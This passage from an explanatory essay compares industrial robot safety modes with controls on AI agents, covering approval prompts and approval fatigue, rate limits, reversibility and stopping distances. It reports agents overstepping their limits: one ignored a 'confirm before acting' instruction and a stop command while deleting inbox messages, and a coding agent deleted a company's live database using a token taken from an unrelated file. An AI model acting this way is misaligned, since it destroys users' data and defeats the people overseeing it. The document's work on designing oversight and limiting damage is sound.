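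This reply is weak when an agent can combine tools. A robot with a tool changer normally holds one tool at a time, while an agent has all of its tools available at once. Reading customer records may be acceptable, and so may sending web requests, but an agent that can do both can leak the records. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, and a company that assesses each tool separately will miss the dangerous combinations.

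Tools can also change after approval. Unlike a robot's gripper, a remote connector can be changed by its provider at any time. With a locally installed tool, a company can at least read the code and pin the version. Even an unchanged tool may allow more than the approver had in mind. After files left Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic came to see approving an address as granting every function available there. And a connector that has passed an audit can still deliver a document with hostile instructions, whereas the workpiece in a robot application can't give the robot new instructions.

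Classes of task and tool therefore work best when the user can't widen them. Under Nelson Shea's rule, an office worker who adds a connector to Cowork becomes an integrator and has to make the kind of technical judgement that Anthropic designed the virtual machine to spare them. For connectors that run on the user's own machine, Anthropic leaves the choice to administrators, who are more likely to know what they are connecting.

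## Monitored stop and hand guiding, compared with asking a person to approve each action

In both monitored stop and hand guiding, the robot and the person never move independently at the same time, as Švarný and Hoffmann (2018) point out in *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations*. Many AI agents seem to work similarly, because they halt before an action and wait for someone to approve it.

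### Standing still with the power on

Suppose a robot arm is holding up a heavy casting and a worker has to step in to inspect it. A scanner detects the worker at the edge of the shared space, and the controller stops the arm. The motors stay on to hold the arm in place, while a safety function checks that it doesn't move. According to OSHA, any movement during this standstill triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop, which ends with the power off. Once the worker has left, the robot may resume without anyone pressing a restart button, provided the sensors can confirm that nobody is still inside. Leaving the power on makes restarts faster and reduces wear.

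Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The AI agent counterparts in the last column are analogies.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Yes | End the agent's process and revoke its credentials immediately |
| 1 | The arm brakes under power, then the power goes off | Yes | Let the agent finish or undo the current operation, then revoke its credentials |
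| 2 | The arm brakes under power, and the power stays on | No | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

Cutting the power at once wears out the brakes, which makes the robot less safe over time, according to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015). A category 1 stop spares the brakes but relies on drive electronics to slow the arm, and these usually don't meet the requirements for safety functions. If they failed during the stop, the arm could coast or even speed up, so a reliable timer has to cut the power whether or not they work. A monitored stop is a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. DGUV accepts this only if the control system safely monitors the standstill. Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots* notes that the international standard for emergency stops rules out category 2.

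An agent waiting at an approval prompt is roughly like a robot in a category 2 stop. Its process is still running and its credentials still work, so something outside the model has to hold it there. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow. Even an enforced halt can come too late. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let outside code run before the user had agreed to anything.

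### Leading the arm by hand

In OSHA's example of hand guiding, a worker steers a robot carrying a heavy box and sets the box on a truck. The robot bears the weight but moves only while the worker directs it and keeps a control pressed. According to Universal Robots, the 2011 standard requires the guiding equipment to have an emergency stop button, a three-position enabling device, a monitored stop and an adjustable speed limit that a safety function monitors.

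An enabling device is a hand-operated switch that lets a machine run only while someone keeps it pressed, according to the ISO definition quoted by VTT, a Finnish research institute. In the three-position version, the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go, and also if the worker squeezes harder, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. DGUV adds that loosening a clenched grip back to the middle position must not enable the robot again, and that pressing the switch must never start a movement by itself.

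The standard sets no fixed speed limit for hand guiding, so the integrator has to derive one from the risk assessment. The familiar limit of 250 millimetres per second applies to programming a robot in manual mode. Programming can look identical to hand guiding, since some robots let a worker teach them a path by pulling the arm along, but hand guiding happens during production.

### Where the resemblance ends

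A monitored stop protects a worker who steps into the robot's space without requiring the worker to decide anything. The scanner detects a tired or distracted worker as well as an alert one, and the robot stays still until the worker is out of reach. A coding agent also halts when it tries to do something outside its permissions, but it then shows the request to a person and continues once they click to approve it. The click doesn't make the command any less dangerous, so all the protection comes from the person's judgement.

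Hand guiding requires more of the worker, who has to steer the robot, but stopping it takes no judgement either, because it stops whether the worker lets go or clenches their hand. An approval prompt is safe if the user walks away, because the agent waits, but it is much less safe if the user stays and approves actions out of habit without reading them.

Approval prompts probably belong near the bottom of the robot engineers' order of protective measures, with warnings and training. They are stronger than a warning sign because the agent can't proceed without an answer. But the developer who approves a request may be risking other people's data, whereas a worker beside a robot is protecting their own fingers.

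A closer counterpart to the monitored stop would rely on a condition that software can detect. The company with the billing software could freeze the agent's access to the live database whenever the monthly invoice run starts and restore it when the run ends, without anyone having to make a judgment. This works only where pausing the agent is harmless, and only for dangers that someone can write down as a condition. Software can't easily detect, for example, that a file contains something the customer wouldn't want shared.

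### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. It calls this approval fatigue and says the fatigue appeared within weeks.

The 93% figure doesn't measure how careful users are, because perfectly careful users would produce the same number if 93% of the requests were harmless. Most requests probably are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that a reviewer model deciding in the user's place approved about 99% of real requests. To find out how careful people are, researchers have to show them requests known to be harmful.

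Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from raw invoice rows. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so only someone who knows where the file came from can see the harm.

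| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

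People who saw the short description approved more than half of the harmful requests, even though they had only 12 to judge and were unlikely to have grown tired. Lack of information seems to be a large part of the problem, separate from fatigue. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from arranging them better is uncertain, because the estimated interval includes the possibility of no effect.

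Real prompts are often closer to the top of the table. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 interviews with a survey in which software developers describe their own habits. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true rates of carelessness may well be higher, since few people like to report it. One developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

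Some users respond by changing how they supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This looks a little like hand guiding, except that an agent with automatic approval keeps going when the user stops paying attention, whereas a hand-guided robot stops when the worker lets go. Anthropic doubts that the habit is reliable. The user has to notice that the agent has gone off course, which gets harder as its commands grow more complex or several agents run at once.

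Trębacz and colleagues found that constant prompts drive other users to switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

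Factories have the same problem when maintenance workers bypass safeguards to see what a machine is doing. DGUV advises planning a special troubleshooting mode from the start, with an enabling switch and reduced speed where possible, so that workers have less reason to bypass anything. The sandbox in Claude Code similarly gives developers less reason to bypass approval. It cut approval prompts by 84% while still restricting the agent's access to the computer.

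### Can more prompts make an agent less safe?

Asking a person about more actions may not always help. One reason is that attention is limited, so each prompt leaves a little less for the next. Anthropic's observations and the developers' own accounts support this. The argument also assumes that most prompts concern harmless actions, which OpenAI's figures support, and that people who keep approving harmless requests become more likely to approve a harmful one, which is plausible but has less evidence behind it.

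Even if all of this is true, extra prompts make an agent less safe only if they cause more misses than they prevent. The share of harmful actions that people stop is the share that triggers a prompt times the share of those that the person refuses. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. If it asks about the 100 that look riskiest, and these include 8 of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful requests stops 7.2 on average. Asking about all 1,000 shows the reviewer all 10, but the reviewer stops fewer than before if their refusal rate for harmful requests has dropped below 72%.

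So the key question is how steeply the refusal rate falls as prompts accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, knew of no study that had measured this for people reviewing agents' actions, and simulated it instead. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. After 45 requests, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions. When the simulated agent asked about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

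This shows that the argument is coherent, but not that it is true of people. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The 64% also can't be applied to ordinary use, because about two thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, and the share in ordinary use is presumably tiny.

The second half of the argument doesn't depend on the shape of the fatigue curve. If a user gets so many prompts that they switch to Full Access, their refusal rate falls to zero at once. OpenAI's observations make this the better-supported half, although Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many users switch.

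Defenders of approval prompts can still argue that rare, well-chosen prompts work. People do seem to pay more attention to requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Rare prompts also take little time. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and only 3 did once the reviewer model took over. At the 33 seconds Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, 720 decisions would take more than six and a half hours, and 3 would take under two minutes.

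The best evidence against the reply comes from Yan's experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on each action separately. Others first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, users had personally approved 133.

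Reducing the number of prompts is therefore not enough. But Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so their remaining prompts were neither rare nor well chosen. A day of 18 actions is also too short to show the fatigue that builds up over weeks. The experiment is much stronger evidence against letting each user choose the prompts than against making prompts rare.

The company with the billing software could make that choice centrally. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of developers said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. If the answer is always no, the company can block the action instead of asking each time. It can let the agent edit and test its copy of the code without approval, and keep prompts for decisions that need a person, such as releasing a fix to customers.

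Choosing those prompts well is still difficult, because a harmful request can look routine, as report.csv did. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt still let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and it did no better than the plain log when the harm depended on several earlier steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing work by Google DeepMind, warns that an attacker may also exploit fatigue. If a single wrong click could expose the whole customer database, the company needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

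It can also add safeguards that keep working even as the reviewer's judgement gets worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends breaks, rotating people between tasks and later audits for this reason. At the billing company, a second developer could check a sample of each week's approvals and count how many should have been refused.

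## Speed and separation monitoring: stopping before harm is done

In speed and separation monitoring, nobody has to approve the robot's movements, because the arm must always be able to stop before anyone reaches it. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person. The controller slows the arm as that distance shrinks and stops it if the distance falls to a calculated minimum, called the protective separation distance.

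This model is attractive for a company whose developers are tired of approval prompts. The company could let an AI agent work without asking, provided it can always stop the agent before the damage becomes serious. Whether that can work depends on what makes the calculation sound for robots.

### The protective distance, term by term

The distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the arm stands still. During that time the person keeps walking, and the arm keeps moving until the controller has reacted and the brakes have done their work. The formula adds up these movements, plus some allowances for reach and error:

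S = vH(TR + TS) + vR·TR + B + C + ZR + ZS

| Term | Meaning | Source of the value | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| vH | Speed of the person towards the robot | Measured live, or assumed to be 1.6 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| TR | Reaction time, from detection until the arm begins to brake | Data for the sensor and controller | 0.1 s |
| TS | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | The robot maker's measurements | 0.3 s |
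| vR | Speed of the robot towards the person | The controller | 1.0 m/s |
| B | Distance the arm covers while braking | The robot maker's measurements | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | ISO 13855 | 0.2 m |
| ZR and ZS | Uncertainty about where the robot and the person are | Accuracy of the robot and the sensor | 0.1 m together |

With these values, the person covers 0.64 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 while braking, and the allowances add 0.3, for a total of 1.19 metres. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and stops in 0.1 seconds, it needs about a centimetre to brake, and the total falls to about 0.66 metres. At a quarter of the speed, the robot still needs more than half the distance, because the person doesn't slow down and the allowances stay the same.

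A speed of 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walk. It is one of the approach speeds assumed in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, which engineers use to decide how far from a hazard to put a safeguard. The 2024 edition starts from 2 metres per second, according to the trade site Motion and Mechatronics, and that would lengthen the distance in the first example to 1.35 metres. Neither speed allows for someone running. At 3 metres per second, a person covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to stop, so a distance of 1.19 metres would be too short even if the arm never moved towards them.

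An integrator can put worst-case values into the formula and get one fixed distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains that ISO's 2016 specification also allows the system to recalculate the distance continuously from the actual speeds of the person and the robot. The paper cites a sorting task in which safety zones of varying size cut the completion time by 10%. It also proposes using thermal cameras to tell people from transport vehicles. Ordinary sensors can't do this, so the arm slows down for a passing vehicle as it would for a worker, even though hitting the vehicle would cause only financial loss.

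### Errors in speed, delay and position

Marvel and Norcross (2016), of NIST, the US institute for measurement and standards, analysed and tested the equation in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, paying close attention to the input values. Small errors in these values add up quickly. In the first example above, an extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, since the person and the arm are both still moving. Underestimating the person's speed by half a metre per second leaves the distance 20 centimetres short. A position error of 10 centimetres adds only 10 centimetres.

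The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 accounts for some of this by adding distance for the tolerances of different measuring methods, according to *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with the standards expert at the sensor maker SICK.

Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, tested speed and separation monitoring on an industrial arm with a reach of 1.8 metres, using a laser scanner originally built for railways. The robot's controller reported the position of its joints every 8 milliseconds, but the scanner that tracked the person was much slower. To make up for the delay, the researchers loaded a copy of the robot's program into their system and calculated where the arm was about to be. They had no such program for the person, so they extrapolated the person's next position from the last few. Videos confirmed that the system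 kept a safe distance, but only within limited ranges of robot and human speed. The first experiment used a dummy, and in early tests with a person, a table stood between the person and the robot.

In this trial, the robot was more predictable than the person. An AI agent is more like the person, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and nobody can load its program in advance to see what it will do next. A company that wants to stop an agent in time therefore has to rely mostly on quickly detecting problems and reacting to them.

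### The loss before the stop

There is always a delay between an agent's first harmful action and the moment someone stops it. The company can estimate how much damage fits into that delay:

loss before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop) × largest loss per action

This formula is an analogy to the robot equation and does not come from any standard. Suppose the company with the billing software lets an agent issue refunds of at most $50 each. The agent can issue 30 a minute, and the company needs 5 minutes in all to notice a problem and stop the agent. The company can lose at most $7,500 before it stops the agent. If it limits the agent to 6 refunds a minute, the maximum loss is $1,500.

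If detection takes the same time at either speed, slowing the agent by 80% cuts the loss by 80%, a greater benefit than slowing the robot gave. But detection may take longer when the agent is slower. If the alarm goes off at the hundredth suspicious refund, the company has lost $5,000 by then at either speed, and the slower agent just takes 17 minutes to get there instead of three. A rate limit helps most when something other than the number of bad refunds triggers the alarm, such as a customer's complaint or a check every few minutes.

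Stopping the agent also doesn't recall refunds it has already sent to the payment system, which correspond to a robot's braking distance. If 20 of them are waiting in a queue, the company has to add $1,000 to its estimate.

The most similar published formula comes from Google. Brown's *Know thy enemy* ranks the risks to online services by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplying by the expected number of failures a year and the share of users affected. The result is an average yearly loss, but a protective distance has to be sufficient even when things go worse than average. If detection usually takes a few minutes but takes an hour on a Sunday night, the refund agent could lose $90,000 before anyone steps in. Brown warns that the inputs are often guesses, and aims only to get them right to within a factor of ten. That may be good enough for ranking risks,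 but a company that underestimates its detection time by a factor of ten will underestimate its loss by the same factor.

The time it takes to stop an agent is easier to control, because the company can prepare for it. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends having a "Big Red Button" ready for risky changes and trying every change on a small scale first. Google learned the value of small trials when a configuration change that seemed harmless crippled YouTube for 13 minutes. A refund agent that ran at full speed for 13 minutes could lose $19,500.

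All of this assumes that the monitor does eventually notice, and how often monitors miss things is a separate problem.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the company's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it. The founder said the deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage.

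The loss formula doesn't help here because the agent needed only one harmful action, and the largest loss from that action was the whole database. Limiting the agent to one action an hour would have made no difference, and neither would a monitor that raised the alarm a minute later.

The hosting company, Railway, had a safeguard against this, but only for deletions made from its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account of the incident, that customers could undo those deletions for 48 hours, while deletions made through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway knew about the difference. In a Railway support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

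PocketOS got its data back because Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters. Railway then extended the 48-hour window for undoing deletions to those made through its programming interface, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May. This gives customers a new stopping distance. An agent can still delete a database in seconds, but anyone who notices within two days can reverse the deletion. Customers still lose the hours of outage, and the window helps only if the agent can't shorten it.

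### A leaked secret

If the agent publishes a password for the company's cloud servers by mistake, stopping the agent won't prevent other people from using the password. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test in which someone found and used an access token 127 seconds after it leaked to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When Comparitech exposed cloud keys on purpose, the first attack was over in less than four minutes. Five minutes, which seemed tolerable for refunds, would be too long here.

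The loss formula omits something the robot equation includes, which is how far a person walks while the arm brakes. The omission matters here because an attacker who has the key keeps using it after the agent has stopped. The delay should therefore be measured up to the moment someone disables the key.

Automatic quarantine can be quick. In *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, ramimac published a key on GitLab, a similar site, with automatic detection switched on, and a quarantine restricted the key 22 seconds later. The email warning arrived 5 seconds after the quarantine, so a person who waited for it would have been slower than the software. The 22 seconds and the 127 seconds come from single tests on different sites, and ramimac suspects that attackers pay less attention to GitLab, so the two times are only roughly comparable.

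A company can disable a leaked password, but if the agent sends out customer records such as medical histories, nothing the company does later will make the recipient forget them.

### Many agents in parallel

A limit of 6 refunds a minute keeps one agent's loss to $1,500. If the company runs 40 agents like this and they all make the same mistake, it loses $60,000 before the stop, even though each agent stays within its limit and may look normal on its own. Stopping them one at a time, at 15 seconds each, would take another 10 minutes.

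The company can deal with this by limiting the shared account instead of each agent. If the payment system accepts no more than 30 refunds a minute from all agents together, the original figure of $7,500 holds however many agents are running. A single switch at the payment system also stops them all.

### Can the action be undone?

The refund calculation works because the harm builds up in small amounts and stopping the agent prevents the rest. The company may never recover some of the refunds, but it can afford to lose them. Before using the formula, it has to check whether any single action could do damage that it can neither tolerate nor undo.

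*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the agent or person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS met the first requirement through backups it didn't control, but failed the second because it needed Railway's help. A leaked customer record fails the third, however good the backups are.

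They sort actions into five classes, from R0, which includes reading data, to R4, the most cautious class, which includes sending information to outsiders and anything the software doesn't recognise. Of the 536 agent tools in their register, 203 are rated above R0, and more than half of those (115) are rated R4. The ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and 67 were higher. People can disagree about whether an action is reversible even after looking at it closely, partly because they make different assumptions about who might see the result.

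Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else add legitimate work, and then restored the original from a saved copy, which erased the later work. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes had to wait for someone to resolve them. An action may therefore become harder to reverse over time, as other people build on it. A slow monitor lets more harm accumulate and makes the existing harm harder to repair.

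Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not necessarily restore what it changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context, the text it is working from, can always go back to an earlier point, but the outside world often can't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several 2026 works, mostly preprints, which show that a restored agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect outside, unless the system keeps a record of them. For example, a refund agent restored to the moment before a payment could pay the customer twice.

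### Checking before, after or in between

*GoEX* (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having people check the results afterwards. To make this acceptable, it relied on an undo function and limits on the damage. For example, the system could keep a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. These are the right conditions, and where neither holds, the check has to come before the action. *Parallax* (2026) divides actions similarly. Its system saves the state of a file or database before any destructive change, but the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

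Checking beforehand doesn't always require a person. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well it can be reversed, and a sequence gets the score of its worst step. A sequence of nine harmless steps and one irreversible step therefore scores zero. This rule is sensible because an average would obscure the irreversible step. In the main tests, the gate refused anything below 0.8.

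The gate improved the agents' task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of task. It mostly helped weaker models with airline bookings, and stronger models often did worse with it. The best model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Some tasks require irreversible actions, so a gate that refuses all such actions will prevent agents from completing those tasks. Kang and colleagues also note that a task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so the tests can't settle whether the gate's benefits justified the lower scores.

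If a person decides instead, they will have to answer more prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and their gate would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, slightly more often than a simple rule that required it before every change. Classifying actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of prompts in this test, so it may do little by itself to relieve the approval fatigue described earlier.

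An agent's actions can also be checked after it has acted but before they take effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects the agent's changes inside a controlled environment, compares them with what the application approved, and only then makes them permanent. This catches side effects that approval beforehand can miss. For instance, an agent may have permission to update a database, but the update may also send a notification that nobody approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, the system let all the correct runs through and blocked every incorrect change that the researchers tried.

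Delaying an action's effect gives the company a stopping distance even when the effect could not be undone later. For example, an email can still be cancelled while it sits in an outbox. The table applies this reasoning to the cases above, but no standard prescribes where it places them.

| Action | Does the harm build up gradually? | What can cut it off? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $50 | Yes | Blocking further refunds | Afterwards, with a shared rate limit |
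| Deleting a database with no way back | No | Nothing | Before |
| Deleting a database with a 48-hour undo window | The outage grows, but the data is recoverable | Restoring the data in time | Before if an outage is unaffordable, otherwise within the window |
| Publishing a cloud password | Yes, once someone finds it | Disabling the password | Before, with automatic disabling as a backup |
| Sending customer records to an outsider | No | Nothing | Before |
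| Email held in an outbox | Not until it goes out | Deleting the email | Before release |

Delays can also slow an agent's work. Holding a refund notice for ten minutes bothers nobody, but an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can continue loses ten minutes with every message. The company will be tempted to shorten the delay, as a factory is tempted to move the scanner closer to the robot. The company can do this safely only if it also detects mistakes faster.

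## Power and force limiting: allowing contact but capping the harm

Under power and force limiting, a robot doesn't have to stop before it touches a worker, but engineers make sure it can't hit or squeeze hard enough to do serious harm. The equivalent for an AI agent is a cap on the damage it can do, which is most useful where monitoring is slow. The refund agent from the previous section could lose $90,000 if nobody noticed a problem for an hour. A firm limit of $2,000 a day would hold the loss to $2,000 a day, however late anyone noticed.

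### Clamping and impact

ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the body part can recoil. Nelson Shea, quoted in Control Design, compares transient contact to a bump or knock and says people can tolerate a lot of it.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) limits the force a robot may exert on a clamped chest to 140 newtons. For a brief impact, the limit doubles to 280 newtons, but only for the first half second. The limits for the skull and face do not double.

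A clamped worker also can't get away. DGUV therefore requires a way for people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot arm's brakes. If the designers can't rule out clamping, it should affect only the worker's hands and arms.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has to slow down before it hits someone. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men, and the force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact. A robot that takes a tenth of a second to react would still be moving at full speed at that point. The integrator therefore has to convert the force limit into a speed limit that applies before contact.

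*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets out the derivation. A robot with effective mass mR moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass mH, which is at rest. The tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is at its peak. Because the collision conserves momentum, the shared speed is mR·v/(mR + mH). The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

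1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR

The missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k, so at the highest permitted force:

F²/2k = ½μv², and therefore v = F/√(μk)

It doesn't matter whether the body part then bounces off or moves along with the robot, because the force has already peaked.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's values for the chest, an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. For the robot, ISO adds half the mass of the moving parts to the full load, so an arm with 14 kilograms of moving parts and a 3-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms. The reduced mass of the chest and robot is then 8 kilograms, and a force limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of about 0.63 metres per second. At that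 speed, the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres in the model.

The table compares this with other contacts for the same robot. The clamped cases assume that the body part is immovable, as *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* advises.

| Contact | Force limit | Effective mass of the body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, clamped | 140 N | Immovable | 0.28 m/s |
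| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | Immovable | 0.16 m/s |

That advice matters most for hands. ISO's specification halves the force limit for clamping but does not change the masses in the model. An integrator who only halved the limit would let the robot approach a hand on a table at 0.68 metres per second. According to the model, the robot would then press on the trapped hand with almost 590 newtons, more than four times the limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates a much lower speed of 0.13 metres per second for the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, where it could clamp a hand.

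The robot's weight has a limited effect on the contact force when the person can recoil. Even an extremely heavy robot could touch a chest at 0.28 metres per second without exceeding 280 newtons, because the chest would move out of the way. But the robot would still have most of its energy and could keep pushing. DGUV adds that the robot must not knock the worker over.

The speed in the formula is also the relative speed between the robot and the worker, so a limit on the robot's speed caps only the robot's contribution to the harm. If a worker walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second, the model gives a force of more than 700 newtons.

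### Where the limits come from

According to DGUV's notes, the limits come from several sources. The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly clamped 29 body locations on 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The doubling for brief impacts comes from two older papers. The 280-newton limit for the chest is a force limit, so it does not come from the Mainz pain tests.

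The Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg, a German applied research institute, later tested impacts as well. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports about 29,000 results from 112 volunteers and 28 body locations. For clamping, a supervisor turned a hand crank that pressed a rod against the volunteer's body. The volunteer held a switch, similar to a robot's three-position enabling device, that made the rod spring back when pushed all the way. For impacts, the supervisor let a weighted pendulum swing a little faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow. The doctors ruled out all tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could knock someone unconscious, so its limits are estimated from a jaw muscle.

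Fraunhofer and DGUV both set the limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. Three quarters of the thresholds fall below that value, so about three quarters of people would feel slight pain at the limit.

For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the third quartile was about 110 newtons. The next table compares different Fraunhofer thresholds for the 10-kilogram robot, with speeds calculated from the model above.

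| Force limit | Measured pain thresholds below it | Highest speed | Time to move half a metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 N (ISO) | All | 0.63 m/s | 0.8 s |
| 110 N | Three quarters | 0.25 m/s | 2 s |
| 68 N | Half | 0.15 m/s | 3.3 s |
| 15 N | None | 0.03 m/s | 15 s |

The highest threshold that Fraunhofer recorded was 240 newtons, and ISO's limit is above even that. The true maximum may be higher, because if the hardest blow didn't hurt, the researchers recorded its force as the threshold. Fraunhofer's limit would bring the robot back to the flat speed limit of 2006.

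To choose a row, a committee has to decide how many workers may feel slight pain in an accident and how much slower the robots should be to prevent it. The data can't settle that. Women felt pain at lower forces on the breastbone, so the same limit would hurt a larger share of an all-female crew. The Fraunhofer team later recalculated the limits for a workforce that is 70% male and again got 110 newtons for the breastbone.

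The Mainz pressure limits are also in doubt. Fraunhofer tested a control group of 11 people with the same kind of clamping device, and this group felt pain at much lower pressures than the Mainz subjects. For the abdominal muscle, Fraunhofer proposes 40 newtons per square centimetre, while the Mainz figure is 140. The forces at which the two groups felt pain differed much less, so the discrepancy may come from how the teams measured or analysed pressure.

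Behrens and Pliske's study had only eleven participants, but they note that a South Korean study got similar results. They do not believe that the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO nevertheless kept its 2016 limits unchanged in the 2025 edition.

### Why pain, and what it costs

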